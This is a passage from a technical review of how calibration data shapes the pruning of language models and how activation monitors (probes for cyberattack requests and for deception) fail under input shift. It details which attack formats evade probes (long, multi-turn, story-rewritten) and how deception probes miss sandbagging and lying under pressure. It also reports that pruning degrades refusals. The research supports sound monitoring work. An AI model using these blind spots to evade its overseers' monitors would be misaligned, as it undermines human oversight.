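3. Use the activations to score every weight, neuron or expert.
4. Delete the lowest-scoring ones until a chosen share is gone. When the parts are weights, this share is called the sparsity.
5. In some methods, adjust or retrain what is left.

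A calibration set of that size contains about 262,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and helps determine which of several billion weights pruning keeps.

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input over a calibration set, then removes the lowest-scoring weights, which can include weights that are useful for other inputs. In an invented example, two weights feed the same neuron. The first is 0.8, and its input has a norm of 1 over a set of prose and 50 over an equally large set of code. The second is 0.1, and its input has a norm of 20 over either set. When calibrated on prose, Wanda scores the weights 0.8 and 2 and deletes the first. When calibrated on code, it scores them 40 and 2 and deletes the second.

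Replacing one of the 128 prose sequences with code raises the first input's norm to about √(127/128 × 1² + 1/128 × 50²), or 4.5. The first weight then scores 3.6 and is kept. Few real cases will be this clear, but with no code in the calibration set, the engineer can't tell this weight from one that is useless on every input. The same is true of an expert that the router never picks on the calibration text.

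### Prune potential in image classifiers

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers first. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, defined a network's prune potential on an input distribution D:

prune potential on D = the largest share of weights an engineer can remove while the error on D rises by at most 0.5 percentage points

They removed weights in stages and retrained the network after each stage. They then measured prune potential on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions. These are the results when they removed the smallest weights first, averaged over the types of corruption:

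| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 each need only 2% of their weights on ordinary images, but on corrupted images WRN16-8 needs about 4% and VGG16 about 19%. When enough random noise was added to the images, none of ResNet20's weights could be pruned without a meaningful loss of accuracy, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

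A bad calibration set can't explain these losses, because scoring weights by size uses no data. But the retraining used clean images, and an engineer who also tested only on clean images would prune too far. Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine kinds of corruption to the training images and tested on the remaining kinds. This restored much of the prune potential, though it was still much lower for some of the new corruptions. The training and test corruptions belonged to the same four broad types, so the researchers expect less benefit when images change in a very different way.

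They advise pruning fully only if training and pruning can account for every shift in the inputs, pruning moderately if the shifts are partly known, and not pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur. Taken literally, the last rule would forbid pruning almost any general-purpose language model, since nobody can list everything its users will ask.

Pruning doesn't always make a network more fragile. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by Diffenderfer and colleagues in which some pruned image classifiers handled corrupted images better than the unpruned ones. Whether pruning helped or hurt depended on the architecture and the pruning method. In their own tests, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that methods that pick out a working subnetwork from randomly initialised weights made classifiers more robust to fine-grained noise. For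 those corruptions, higher accuracy on clean images sometimes went with lower accuracy on noisy ones, so neither high nor low clean accuracy is a reliable guide to robustness.

### Losing code but keeping common sense

Language models face a wider range of inputs than these classifiers, and a pruned one can lose a whole ability while appearing to work fairly well. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with different calibration sets of 128 sequences each. They used Wanda and another common method, SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

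They tested general language (predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions), common sense, code and maths. For each test they divided the pruned model's score by the intact model's, which gives the share of the ability retained. These are the percentages for LLaMA-3.1-8B after SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights:

| Calibration set | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
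|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The balanced mixture contains 32 sequences for each of the four abilities. Average accuracy on the two commonsense tests differed by only 2.85 percentage points between the best and worst of these four calibration sets, but retained coding ability was 51.9 points lower with C4 than with the balanced mixture. An engineer who calibrated on C4, a common default, and tested only common sense would not notice that the model could hardly program.

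Xu and colleagues describe two ways an average can hide this kind of damage. It can leave out some abilities, as the commonsense average leaves out code and maths. Even an average that includes every ability can hide losses on one, because gains on another may cancel them. When they pruned with Wanda at 60% sparsity, using C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K and MetaMath as calibration sets, the averages over all four abilities were between 34.0% and 34.9%. But results from the four sets differed by about 7 points on general language, 7 on code and 6 on maths.

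The damage also appears at different sparsities for different abilities. These are the percentages that LLaMA-3.1-8B retained when Xu and colleagues pruned it with Wanda and C4:

| Sparsity | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 99 | 101 | 104 |
| 30% | 98 | 98 | 93 | 88 |
| 40% | 91 | 96 | 78 | 65 |
| 50% | 77 | 92 | 43 | 32 |
| 60% | 42 | 81 | 1 | 12 |

This is another form of prune potential. How much of the model is redundant depends on the task. The highest tested sparsity that keeps at least 90% of the original score is 50% for common sense, 40% for general language, 30% for code and 20% for maths.

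The choice of calibration set mattered more as more weights were pruned. With SparseGPT, the balanced mixture's lead over C4 in average retention grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 9.6 at 40%, 17.2 at 50% and 18.8 at 60%. This is probably because the first weights removed score low on almost any text, while later cuts remove weights that matter for some inputs. Similarly, in the insurance model of ecosystems, losing species can look harmless for a long time before performance suddenly falls.

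### What a balanced mixture can't cover

The balanced mixture doesn't protect every ability equally well. Calibrating on MetaMath preserved more maths ability than it did, and a mixture with extra code preserved 59.8% of coding ability but only 21.8% of maths ability. At a fixed sparsity, keeping one weight means deleting another. Even the balanced mixture lost nearly half of the coding ability at 60% sparsity, so broad calibration reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

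The four kinds of text in the balanced mixture also match the four abilities in the tests. Xu and colleagues partly checked this with a second set of benchmarks that shared no tasks with the calibration set or the first tests. The balanced mixture still beat C4, by 64.4% to 44.4%, which is good evidence that it preserved more than a few familiar question formats. But engineers can only add text for abilities they think of, and this mixture included none for refusing harmful requests or writing Polish. The experiments tested neither ability.

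Finding suitable text is less of a problem. Xu and colleagues also had each model write calibration text for the four abilities, then kept the passages that weren't repetitive and were about as predictable as real examples. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, this text did slightly worse than the balanced mixture on LLaMA-3.1-8B (57.1% against 58.8%) and slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B (75.8% against 74.0%).

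SparseGPT was more sensitive to the calibration set than Wanda. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest, though they say the difference doesn't prove it. Wanda still lost most of LLaMA's coding ability at 60% sparsity, retaining 1.3% with C4 and 14.7% with the balanced mixture. Deleting the smallest weights, which requires no calibration data, did even worse overall, retaining an average of 9.5%.

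### Which experts survive?

Experts are an attractive target for pruning because they take up most of a model's memory, although only a few run for each token. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) studies two models in which experts account for about 54 of 58 gigabytes. Both models use the same experts to process images and text.

Kim scores an expert by how much its layer's output changes when the router can't select it, and calculates this separately for text and image tokens. The method is more likely to keep an expert that is important for text, and less likely to keep one that is important for the parts of an image that receive little attention from the text.

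The default calibration set was 1,000 descriptions and conversations about images, mostly natural photographs. After Kim removed half the experts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, its score on questions about charts fell from 85.3 to 69.6. Kim then replaced 300 of the examples with charts and explanations of them, and repeated the pruning. This time the chart score was 83.5, close to the intact model's. A broader visual reasoning score rose by 4.1 points, and two other tests hardly changed.

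The new calibration set reversed the decision on 760 of the 6,144 experts. Half of the experts are deleted either way, so 380 that would have been deleted were kept, and 380 others were deleted instead. Changing about one in eight of the surviving experts was enough to undo most of the damage on charts. When Kim changed only the data behind the text scores, 776 decisions flipped, compared with 248 for the image scores. So the sensitivity came mostly from the text scores, even though the new examples were about pictures.

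The 380 newly deleted experts may have been spare, since the other three tests in this comparison show little or no loss, but they may also matter for a kind of image that none of the tests includes. Kim recommends a varied calibration set by default, with examples from the intended use if the engineer knows what it is. If the engineer doesn't know, Kim suggests adding charts, documents and images of text as an easy precaution.

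### Deleting experts that cover for each other

Whether an expert is expendable also depends on which others remain. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give a small example in which a layer's output is the average of three experts' outputs, and deleting one leaves the average of the other two. For simplicity, the outputs are single numbers:

| Experts' outputs | Average | Change if the first goes | Change if the second goes | Change if the third goes |
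|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

The output sizes are the same in both rows, but the first expert is the safest to delete in one row and the second is the safest in the other. Any score based only on how often and how strongly an expert is active would therefore be wrong for at least one row.

Song and Zheng's method calculates the exact change from deleting any single expert, including the effect of the substitute that the router picks. When they used it to delete half the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash, the model averaged 40.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for an established method and 44.8 for the intact model. However, the calculation is exact only for one deletion at a time, and deleting half the experts may also remove the substitutes.

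One remedy is to delete some components, score the rest again and repeat. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, did this with channels, which are whole rows or columns of weights. Removing half of the channels at once severely damaged Qwen2.5-14B, but removing them in six steps, with rescoring between steps, gave a lower perplexity of about 44.

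Kim got worse results from pruning experts in two steps than in one. On InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, the chart score was 76.7 with one step and 54.3 with two. Kim's explanation is that scores from a partly pruned model no longer describe the original model's redundancy. Wu and colleagues would presumably reply that the later scores should describe the pruned model, because that is the one people will use. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to show who is right.

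### When the calibration text matters less

In other experiments, the source of the calibration text made little difference. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned the experts of gpt-oss-20b. In each layer, they looked for the set of experts that best reproduced the layer's original output on the calibration text. They could remove about half the experts before the model did worse than the original, and using more than a small number of calibration sequences did not consistently help. Calibrating only on English worked well for seven languages, including Arabic and Japanese, until they pruned more aggressively.

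The type of calibration text had a modest effect. The model pruned using competition maths scored 40.8% on a maths test and 58.5% on a general knowledge test, while the one pruned using C4 scored 38.9% and 61.7%. The intact model scored lower than both, at 36.5% and 56.3%. Pruning may have helped, but tests on which a model improves after losing experts are unlikely to show what those experts did on other inputs. The tests also didn't include code.

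According to Xu and colleagues, Williams and Aletras (2024) compared six calibration sources at sparsities up to 50% and found only modest differences in accuracy averaged over general benchmarks. Xu and colleagues got a similar result at 40% sparsity. With Wanda, seven sources differed by 2.7 points in average retention, but by 7.4 on code and 9.1 on maths. With SparseGPT, they differed by 6.2 points on average, 19.4 on code and 21.2 on maths. So lower sparsity reduces the effect of the calibration source, but much of the apparent agreement between sources comes from averaging.

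Wu and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-14B using data from either a single source or a mixture of encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and maths. After they removed a quarter of the model, it averaged 53.96% across six tests with the single source and 53.94% with the mixture. After they removed half, it averaged 35.9% with the single source and 37.35% with the mixture. All six tests covered common sense or simple science, so they couldn't show whether the code and maths in the mixture had protected the model's coding and maths abilities.

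*SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration text differently. It removes whole blocks, each made up of attention heads and a feed-forward network, then uses the text to fit a linear formula that approximates what each missing block would have added to the residual stream. With 256 samples of C4, this correction raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy by up to 15.7 points. On Vicuna-7B, it sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 4.4 points, and changing the domain of the calibration text didn't solve this.

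Bahri and colleagues think the missing blocks in Vicuna did something too complicated for a linear formula. If so, better text couldn't help much, because the formula can't represent what the text would reveal. The calibration text matters more when it determines which specialised components survive. In Kim's study it determined which experts to keep, so the two results are compatible. The seven tests in *SHIFT-LLM* are again multiple-choice or yes/no questions, so we can infer little from them about code, maths or refusals.

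### Refusals after depth pruning

A standard pruning test may also leave out the ability to refuse harmful requests. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured this ability after removing whole blocks from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones. The safety score was the average of the share of unsafe requests the model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered.

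Removing two of the 16 blocks from Llama-3.2-1B lowered this score from 0.83 to about 0.63. The model seems to have kept three quarters of its original score, but a model that never refuses anything would get 0.5, because it answers all the harmless requests. Correcting for this gives

(0.63 − 0.5) / (0.83 − 0.5) ≈ 0.39

So by this measure Llama kept about 40% of its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, and the four models kept between 29% and 64%. Other abilities declined more. No model kept more than 7% of its maths score or more than 5% of its score for calling software functions correctly.

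A model's safety score can fall without the model giving dangerous help. Dhoka and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the beginning, so a damaged model that writes nonsense would count as complying. Some of the fall could also come from the model refusing harmless requests. It would help to report separate refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests, and to check whether the answers to unsafe requests would be useful to someone who wants to do harm.

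Unlike the loss of code with C4, this loss can't be due to leaving refusals out of the calibration set. Dhoka and colleagues chose the blocks using 126 examples, including 21 from a set of harmful and harmless requests, and 21 each for maths and function calling. But they scored each block by how much it changed the direction of the residual stream, not by its effect on the answers. A small change of direction could still determine whether the model refuses, so including the right inputs isn't enough if the score doesn't measure a block's effect on the answers.

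To repair the models, Dhoka and colleagues briefly trained them on answers generated by the intact versions, which they call healing. The training data covered each damaged ability and included responses to harmful requests. Training on a million tokens, divided equally among the types of data, brought Llama's average retention across six abilities to 0.83. The researchers also used short trial runs to plan the mixture, but training longer on equal amounts worked at least as well when it used as many tokens as the trials and final training combined.

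An average over six abilities can hide a lasting loss of the ability to refuse, just as an average over four can hide a loss of coding ability. Dhoka and colleagues also note that their training data resembled the tests, so the recovery they measured may not extend beyond those tests. A model might relearn how refusals usually begin without recovering its judgement about unfamiliar requests. Testing this would require harmful requests of kinds absent from the repair data.

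### What to report about a pruned model

People who use a pruned model need to know what it has lost on their own inputs, which the engineer may never have considered. A useful report would include:

- **The calibration set.** This means its sources, languages and size, the share of tokens from each source, and whether the data only ranked components or also changed the surviving weights.
- **The pruning procedure.** Besides the method and the share removed, readers need to know whether the engineer calculated new scores along the way, since this helped in one experiment and hurt in another.
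- **Each ability separately, at several levels of pruning.** The intact model's score and the score from guessing should appear alongside.
- **Inputs that the calibration set left out.** Song and Zheng compare the pruned and intact models' predictions separately on four kinds of text in their calibration set and four outside it, which are chat, creative writing, safety and database queries.
- **A second calibration set.** If the results change a lot, the choice of text is affecting what survives.
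- **Refusals.** The rates for harmful and harmless requests should be separate, before and after any repair.
- **The form of the answers.** After Song and Zheng removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it reached the limit on answer length more often than the intact model, which a benchmark average wouldn't reveal.

No list of tests can cover every future input, so the report should also name the important uses nobody tested. For Xu and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-3.1-8B, these would include languages other than English and requests the model should refuse.

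## Do activation monitors keep working when inputs change?

An activation monitor reads a model's internal values as the model runs and raises an alarm if they suggest, for instance, that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model is lying. Developers use a sample of inputs to decide which internal signals to watch, just as engineers who prune a model use one to decide which parts to delete. If the sample leaves out a kind of input, the monitor may miss problems on inputs of that kind.

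### How a probe becomes a monitor

Most activation monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on them and record the numbers in each token's residual stream at a middle layer.
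3. Train the probe to turn these numbers into a score. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over all the tokens.
4. Use a different set of prompts to choose a threshold.
5. Run the probe on each new prompt and step in if the score is above the threshold.

A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model check the prompt.

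New inputs can make a probe fail in two ways. They can mix up the ranking, so that harmful prompts no longer score higher than harmless ones, or they can shift all the scores relative to the threshold. Suppose harmful prompts score 2, harmless ones score −2 and the threshold is 0. If a new format lowers every score by 3, the ranking is still perfect but the monitor misses every harmful prompt. Researchers often report only the ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking. It would be 1 in this example, so a high ROC-AUC on new inputs doesn't guarantee that a monitor with a fixed threshold still works.

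### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but not that the model uses the activation to produce its behaviour. A model can also depend on an activation that contains no information about the input, like that of the component described earlier that outputs 50 on every input. Another problem is that a probe may detect something other than the intended property. If all the lies in its training set are about share trading and all the honest answers are about cooking, it could get a perfect score by detecting finance, but it would then miss lies about cooking.

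*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested both claims. Its prompts listed eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyse, a probe recovered the right action on an average of about 32% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. So the right answer was sometimes readable even though the model gave another one.

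The researchers then pushed the residual stream away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models, and random pushes of the same size corrected fewer mistakes. Later layers therefore respond to this signal when it is strengthened, but how much they respond varies by model. Pushing towards the known right answer corrected all the mistakes in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

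Either claim can also be true on one input distribution and false on another. For example, the Llama-2-7B head that is active on GitHub code is dormant on Wikipedia, so a probe on that head would get very little signal there.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on fairly short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that hid a harmful request among whole code repositories. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. These are percentages, and lower is better in every column:

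| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
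| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The simplest probe missed almost every long attack because it averages token scores over the whole prompt, so a few harmful tokens barely change the result in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With 20 harmful tokens, a 50-token prompt averages 1.4 and is flagged, but a 100,000-token prompt averages almost −1 and is missed.

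The monitor in the second row uses the same kind of linear probe but takes the highest value of a running average. It misses very few long attacks, so the harmful request is still detectable from the activations in a long prompt. But it also flags many harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more positions where the score could be high. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger the monitor 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

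The researchers selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It learns which tokens to give more weight, averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts nearly as well as an attention probe trained on them, and it avoids training on long prompts, which costs 22 times as much.

The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test set, even though its training data included such attacks. It missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their error bars are wide, so small differences between the better probes may not be meaningful.

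Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million long prompts were attacks, the rolling attention probe would catch about 97 of them and flag about 12,300 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Like an importance score, the share of real alarms depends on the mix of inputs, even if the probe works equally well on each kind.

### A separate probe for each kind of deception

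Deception may be harder to monitor than cyberattacks because it takes many forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard deception probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. They trained the probe on factual statements presented as the model's own replies. Each statement followed an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received.

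The probe's AUC was highest, at 0.984, on a dataset in which the model had been openly told to lie. It was lowest, at 0.374, on one that put the model under pressure to lie about facts it knew. On that dataset, the probe gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones more often than not. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about a safety problem, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

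The activations did contain the information. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although some may have relied on quirks of the dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues therefore trained probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, by changing the honest and deceptive instructions. Using one probe for all the datasets, chosen on a small validation sample, raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a probe designed for each.

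The second figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Two further tests suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of these datasets, but was among the top three on only eight.

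Knowing the kind of deception in advance clearly helps, but a company may not know it. It could run all 16 probes at once, but if each had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless answer, about 15% of harmless answers would set off at least one. Some of the probes would also add little protection, because using more probes helps only if they fail on different inputs. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85, so these six would probably miss many of the same lies.

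### Which directions transfer?

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer a more general explanation of why a deception probe fails on new data. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

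They used a standard method, principal component analysis, to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. (These are patterns across many numbers in the residual stream, not components of the network in this report's sense.) A probe trained on role-play but allowed to use only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions did much better on the harder datasets than one that used all the activations:

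| Test dataset | All activations | Directions chosen by a language model | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit because the search used labelled examples from the new dataset. For the middle column, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples at each end of a direction and asked how likely the contrast between them was to apply elsewhere. This method needed no new data and closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. The remaining dataset was easy enough that an ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

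The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of activations. An engineer who kept only a deception probe's most heavily weighted directions would therefore be keeping those that matter for role-play. Yoo and Skapars didn't ablate any directions, so it is unclear whether the model uses the ones that transferred. They studied only one model and one training dataset.

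### Probes that held up

Some probes keep working when inputs change. Ravulapalli and colleagues predicted a model's mistakes with a score that combined a probe's confidence with whether the probe's answer agreed with the model's. They then froze the probe and changed either the nouns and actions, the distracting prose, or the amount of distracting text in the inputs. After each change, the score predicted mistakes better than the model's own confidence in all six models, by an average of 0.100 in AUC. When they combined two changes, the score was still better in five of the six.

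The probe's advantage over the model's own confidence doesn't mean the shift left the probe unaffected. Confidence is also a fairly weak baseline. On the original inputs, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which requires no probe, did almost as well as the probe-based score. The changed inputs also kept the same simple task, so the shift was much smaller than one from role-play to sandbagging.

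Another approach is to describe each activation by its position relative to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) choose several hundred anchors and measure the angle between a new input's activations and each anchor's. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles instead of thousands of raw values.

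One study trained probes to predict, from the first part of a model's solution, whether the model would get a maths problem right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the AUC was 77.9 for a standard probe and 81.8 for an anchored one, where guessing gives 50. When the test moved to the school problems in GSM8K, the standard probe fell to 63.0 and the anchored one only to 75.3. Part of the anchored probe's advantage may come from reading every layer, since the standard probe reads only one.

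Anchoring gave no such benefit for safety monitoring. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between two sets of prompts that can elicit unsafe answers, the average was 77.9 with anchors and 78.3 without. They also report larger losses when they measure how many unsafe answers a probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. When they applied MATH probes from other models to GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was 52.4, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78.5, so the model's activations did contain information that the transferred probes failed to pick up.

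### Do causal signals transfer better?

A probe might transfer better if it reads activations that the model uses to produce the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) that only such activations can be reliable signals, because a mere correlation may disappear on new inputs.

In the name task, for example, they locate the part of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that encodes whether the right name comes first or second. To predict whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly, they copy that part from its run on the new prompt into its runs on several old prompts that it got right. If the copied part encodes "second", the model should now give the second name in each old prompt. The more reliably it does so, the more likely its answer to the new prompt is to be right.

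When the language of the names changed, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. This method predicted the mistakes with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. It was the best method in eight of ten such input shifts across five tasks.

The method also relies on knowing how the model does the task, so a fairer test of where to probe is to train ordinary probes on different activations. Probes on the causal activations usually did better. With names in a new language, a probe on the causal part scored 0.806, compared with 0.541 for a probe on the rest. The exception was rephrased sentences, where the causal part scored 0.665 and the rest scored 0.749.

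Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same idea on programming. They had two models write programs and then judge whether each one was correct, with a yes or no. They looked for six directions that controlled this verdict, trained a probe on them, and used it to predict whether the verdict was right. These are the AUCs when the programming language stayed the same and when it changed:

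| Model | Predictor | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe on causal directions | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Model's confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe on causal directions | 0.713 | 0.646 |

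The causal directions helped on Qwen3-Coder. Random sets of six directions did much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer numbers. On gpt-oss, neither of the two causal methods tested was significantly better than the best alternative. No method transferred reliably between a benchmark of programming puzzles and one of practical tasks. Predictors trained on the puzzles for Qwen3-Coder scored slightly below chance on the practical tasks.

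In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six directions from one run to another changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. But in those same layers, a probe on the six directions was no better than a probe on random directions at predicting whether the verdict was right. This makes sense if the directions represent the verdict itself, because a signal for "yes" is present whether "yes" is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues similarly found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but were weak predictors of mistakes.

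A causal test therefore has to match the monitor's purpose. Directions that control whether a model refuses could help predict refusals, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether refusing was the right decision. Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the program itself was correct, and the causal directions gave no advantage on that task for either model.

### When a dictionary of features no longer fits

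Developers can also monitor features, which are directions that a separate tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns from a model's activations. These features often have a recognisable meaning. The autoencoder's encoder represents each activation with a few features from a large dictionary, and its decoder adds up their directions to reconstruct the activation.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain why such a dictionary fits new inputs less well. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and the dictionary learns to cover the directions used in its training text. On other text, the model uses somewhat different directions. If all the activations lay along a single line and new inputs rotated that line by 30 degrees, a dictionary that contained only the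 old direction would capture cos² 30°, or 75%, of the new activations' squared length. Lim and colleagues call the mismatch between the old and new directions the faithfulness gap and prove limits on the extra reconstruction error that grow with the square of this gap.

Their correction uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs. It first rotates the dictionary to match the new directions, then adjusts each feature's direction to reconstruct the new activations more accurately. They tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts designed to induce false answers, using transcoders, a related tool that reconstructs the output of a feed-forward block. The last column shows how much removing the 32 most important features lowered the model's output logit, where a larger effect means that the features account for more of the behaviour:

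| Correction | Remaining gap | Effect of removing top features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjustment only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap but made the explanation worse. Covering the right directions isn't enough if the features no longer combine correctly. The full correction worked best here, although on Llama-3.1-8B it raised the same measure only from 0.789 to 0.794.

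This correction wouldn't repair a monitor that raises an alarm when a particular feature is active, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Each input still activates the same features with the same strength as before. If a "deception" feature is inactive on a new kind of lie, it will still be inactive after the correction. The correction also requires a sample of the new inputs, so it can't prepare a dictionary for an unanticipated shift.

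### Choosing what to watch

Monitoring the residual stream is usually safer than monitoring a single head. A monitor that read only the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small would miss it if the backup heads took over copying names. The residual stream in a later layer contains the output of both groups. A probe trained while the name movers do most of the copying might still be inaccurate when the backups do it, so developers would have to test the probe with the name movers removed.

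A developer could choose between possible signals by training probes on one kind of input, selecting among them on a second and testing the best one on a third. Yoo and Skapars' results suggest that ranking signals by their importance on the training inputs is a poor substitute. If two signals predict equally well, the developer could ablate or swap each one on each kind of input to see whether the model still uses it, and prefer one that it does. The developer should run the final test at the threshold the monitor will use in practice, and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each kind of input.

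A second monitor is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that checked only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though again with wide error bars. But the language model never checks prompts that the probe confidently scores as harmless. In the earlier example, the harmful request among 100,000 tokens scored almost −1, about the same as a completely harmless prompt, so the language model wouldn't check it. Also sending the language model a small random sample of low-scoring prompts would help find such mistakes.

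Developers can also check whether new inputs resemble the monitor's training inputs. Bakker and Louizos found that real chatbot conversations were further from their anchors than the curated prompts they had trained on, and that probes transferred less well from the curated prompts to the conversations. A low probe score on a prompt far from every anchor is weak evidence that it is harmless.

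## What can be claimed about a safety mechanism found on test prompts?

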